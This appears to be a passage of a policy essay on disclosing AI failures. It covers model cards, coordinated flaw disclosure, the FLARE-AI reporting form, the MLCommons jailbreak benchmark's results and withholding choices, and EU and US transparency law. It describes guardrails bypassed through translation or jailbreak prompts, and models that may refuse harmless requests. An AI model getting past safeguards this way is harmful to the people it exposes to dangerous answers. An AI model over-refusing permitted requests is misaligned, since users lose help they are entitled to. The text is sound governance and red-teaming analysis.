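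*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a checklist for openly downloadable models. The checklist covers whether the developer tested for demographic bias, whether translation gets past the guardrail, and whether the developer repeated the safety tests after further training. These items are useful, but numerical safety evidence is optional, so a job applicant would learn very little about the risk of a wrong rejection from a ticked box for bias testing.

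### Why a bias doesn't fit a system for software bugs

Outsiders often find failures that a developer missed or left out of the model's card. For ordinary software, they can report a vulnerability through coordinated disclosure, and it usually gets an entry in CVE, an international catalogue that helps organisations check whether their software is affected.

CVE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that rejects too many qualified women may keep its data secure and never crash, so its flaw doesn't fit this definition. Even some failures with clear security consequences fit poorly. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the antivirus bypass Skylight found in Cylance's product led to an official warning but no CVE entry.

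The larger difficulty is that everybody expects a model to make some mistakes. Suppose the rental site's developer states that its scam filter blocks 1% of honest messages. One blocked honest message is consistent with that rate. If a tenants' group sends 200 honest messages from second-language writers and the filter blocks 30, the group has strong evidence of a problem, because a 1% error rate would block about two. But if the group instead collects 30 blocked honest messages from users, it can't calculate the error rate, because it doesn't know how many honest messages got through.

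A refusal gap raises the same problem. If a model refuses a request in English but gives a harmful answer to it in Somali, this shows that the guardrail can fail, but not how often it fails in either language. Researchers need to test many requests in both languages to measure that.

The developer may be the only party with enough data to settle a dispute over a reported failure. Cattell and colleagues warn that it could therefore reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check. A misleading report could damage trust in a model that works well. The developer can also change a hosted model without telling users, and researchers may then be unable to reproduce the failure. Even when both sides agree on the problem, the developer may have to retrain the model or change what it is for.

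Under the proposed solution, coordinated flaw disclosure, the developer uses the model card to state what the model is meant to do, with figures where possible, and to list its known limitations. Someone who finds a flaw submits examples and explains how they contradict the card. If the developer rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer won't show the researcher. The developer keeps the examples and uses them to check later versions for the same flaw.

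The panel is the most valuable part of the proposal because it keeps the developer from making the final decision. The definition of a flaw is weaker. Cattell and colleagues limit it to unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. They also let a developer exclude known problems that it does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within a year. A developer could use this rule to keep a known bias out of the process, although it would have to disclose the bias in the card.

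Under another rule, a use that the card doesn't mention still comes into scope if enough people use a general-purpose model for it. This prevents some evasion. If enough people used a chatbot to rank job applicants, its developer couldn't dismiss evidence of unfair rankings just because it had never advertised the chatbot for recruitment.

### One report for many recipients

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build partly on their 2025 work to define a flaw more broadly, as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A bias can therefore count as a flaw even if the developer expected it and no attacker is involved.

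One study surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know which reporting systems existed or which one to use. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The reporting forms also varied in length, with seven fields in one and 53 in another.

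Anonymity is especially important when a deployer profits from a failure, because the people who know about it may work for the deployer. Coordination matters when several models share a failure, as with the package names that models from four companies all invented. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, so a researcher who wants to warn all the affected companies has to fill in a separate form for each.

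FLARE-AI is a single form meant to replace this repeated work. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities instead of the normal process, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. For other reports, the answers determine the next questions. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

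The form then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and the reporter decides which developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases will receive the report. The reporter can also download the report without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it doesn't create a collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal.

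*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes letting recipients subscribe to reports by topic. Meta could receive every report about one of its Llama models, while a government agency could follow reports with consequences for cybersecurity. The proposal would also give legal protection to researchers who test models in good faith.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to it. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes. But nobody has yet shown that the form increases the number of reports or gets flaws fixed sooner.

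Reporting failures to the recipients that Longpre and colleagues list would probably help most when developers want to fix those failures. The list doesn't include the employer or police force that runs a model. Telling the developer about a biased hiring model may lead to a better version, but it doesn't warn applicants or stop an employer from keeping the old one.

### A benchmark that withholds its tests

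MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had to decide how much to publish when it tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a guardrail. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then in versions altered by known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

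That average combines very different results. The rate rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller systems, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the altered requests than to the plain ones. Those three may have been robust or may have failed to understand the altered requests. They may also have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, in which case they would probably refuse some harmless requests too.

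The consortium published some results in full, pooled others and kept the rest for authorised reviewers:

| What it published | What it withheld | Main reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Each system's overall grade and its change under attack | Each system's results for each type of harm or attack | The results were too imprecise |
| The broad categories of attack and their average success | The specific attacks, prompts and code | They could help attackers, and developers could train models on them |
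| The scoring rules and the automated judge's error rates | The judge's models, instructions and thresholds | Developers could tune their models to satisfy the judge |

Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic harm from each disclosure, because a disclosure can't be undone. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the systems. For child sexual exploitation, MLCommons intends to publish results for each system once it can give margins of error, because child-safety experts said these results would help organisations that respond to abuse.

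MLCommons also disclosed that it had mistakenly used one of the tested models to help generate an attack, which may have made that model look more vulnerable than it was. It calculated that the mistake couldn't have changed the model's grade. This admission makes it less likely that MLCommons withheld other material merely to avoid embarrassment.

Outsiders can use the published figures to find another problem. In a comparison with human verdicts, the automated judge wrongly classified 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. If it had made errors at those rates throughout the benchmark, and a share *p* of the answers had really been unsafe, it would have reported this share as unsafe:

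0.836*p* + 0.379(1 − *p*) = 0.379 + 0.457*p*

If the judge had raised false alarms as often in the benchmark as in the comparison, the result would have been at least 37.9%, even if every answer was safe. The reported figures were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge must have raised false alarms much less often in the benchmark, perhaps because the comparison contained harder cases. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the headline figures, and outsiders can't work out the right correction without the answers and the human verdicts.

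Outside researchers can download the same eight models and test them with their own prompts, but a different result wouldn't prove MLCommons wrong, because the prompts would differ. Only reviewers with access to the withheld material can check the original result directly. So far, these reviewers have included a member organisation that examined the attacks. A Google DeepMind employee co-wrote the paper, and Google made two of the eight systems. That is a good reason to let reviewers from outside the consortium see the evidence, though it doesn't suggest that the results are biased.

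The benchmark also wasn't designed to find refusal gaps between groups. It had only 24 requests about hate, too few to compare the 41 groups that Khorramrouz and Levy tested, so releasing the prompts wouldn't make that comparison possible.

### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct rule on error rates. It covers high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups on whom it will be used.

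The instructions go to the deployer, which may be the organisation that profits from the errors. They would still help someone who accuses the deployer of discrimination, because it can't easily claim ignorance of error rates it has received. The Act also requires providers to put the instructions for many high-risk systems in a public database, but it exempts systems for law enforcement, migration and border control. The public therefore might not see the error rates of a police face recognition system.

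Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so some cases of discrimination would qualify. Providers don't have to tell the public.

These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On that timetable, a job applicant can't yet rely on Article 13. Article 73 would also have little effect until those dates, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

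Other rules cover the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models:

| Rules | Date | What developers publish | What they may withhold | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025; the Commission gained enforcement powers a year later | Summaries of safety plans and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | To the EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
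| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A report on each new frontier model; large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Details whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law | To the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety plan | Grounds include trade secrets and public safety | To the state, within 72 hours |

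Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both the EU code and California's law, but neither requires a full table of a chatbot's error rates by language or group. California's law focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A gap in a model's refusals could matter under these rules if it let people get dangerous weapons information, but a biased hiring model would normally fall outside them.

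New York City's Local Law 144, a more modest rule, comes closer to what rejected applicants need. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary comparing selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For the lopsided hiring model described earlier, the summary would show that women's acceptance rate was 72% of men's, but not how many qualified women the model had rejected. A model that accepted equal numbers of men and women but often chose the wrong women could therefore look fair.

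### Do the redaction rules separate danger from embarrassment?

None of the three sets of rules for powerful models lists embarrassment as a reason to withhold information. But they all protect commercial secrets as well as security, so a developer might argue, without claiming any risk from attackers, that a poor error rate is commercially sensitive because competitors could use it in their advertising. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument.

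Developers can also use security grounds to withhold too much. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests in English but only 50% in Somali. Publishing the Somali figure might save some abusers a little time, so the developer could say it is withholding the figure to protect public safety. The redaction rules don't clearly require the developer to weigh that risk against the benefits of publication.

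The better safeguard is to let somebody else see what the developer removed. The AI Office receives the model report under the EU code without these redactions, except where national security law requires them. California's law requires developers to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Investigators can later compare the two versions, but an ordinary reader who sees "trade secret" still can't tell whether the missing passage contains a training method or an embarrassing test result.

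MLCommons gives more specific reasons, which makes its decisions easier to judge. It withholds prompts because attackers could reuse them, and detailed results because they are too imprecise. A legal rule could similarly require a developer to explain how someone could use the withheld information to cause harm. The developer could easily do this for a working prompt, but would have trouble doing it for the false positive rate of a police database.

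The Somali refusal rate is a harder case because both abusers and honest users could benefit from knowing it. A regulator could let the developer withhold the figure for a fixed period while it tries to repair the guardrail, then require publication even if the repair has failed. After reviewing the full figures, the regulator could extend the period if the model's answers were dangerous enough.
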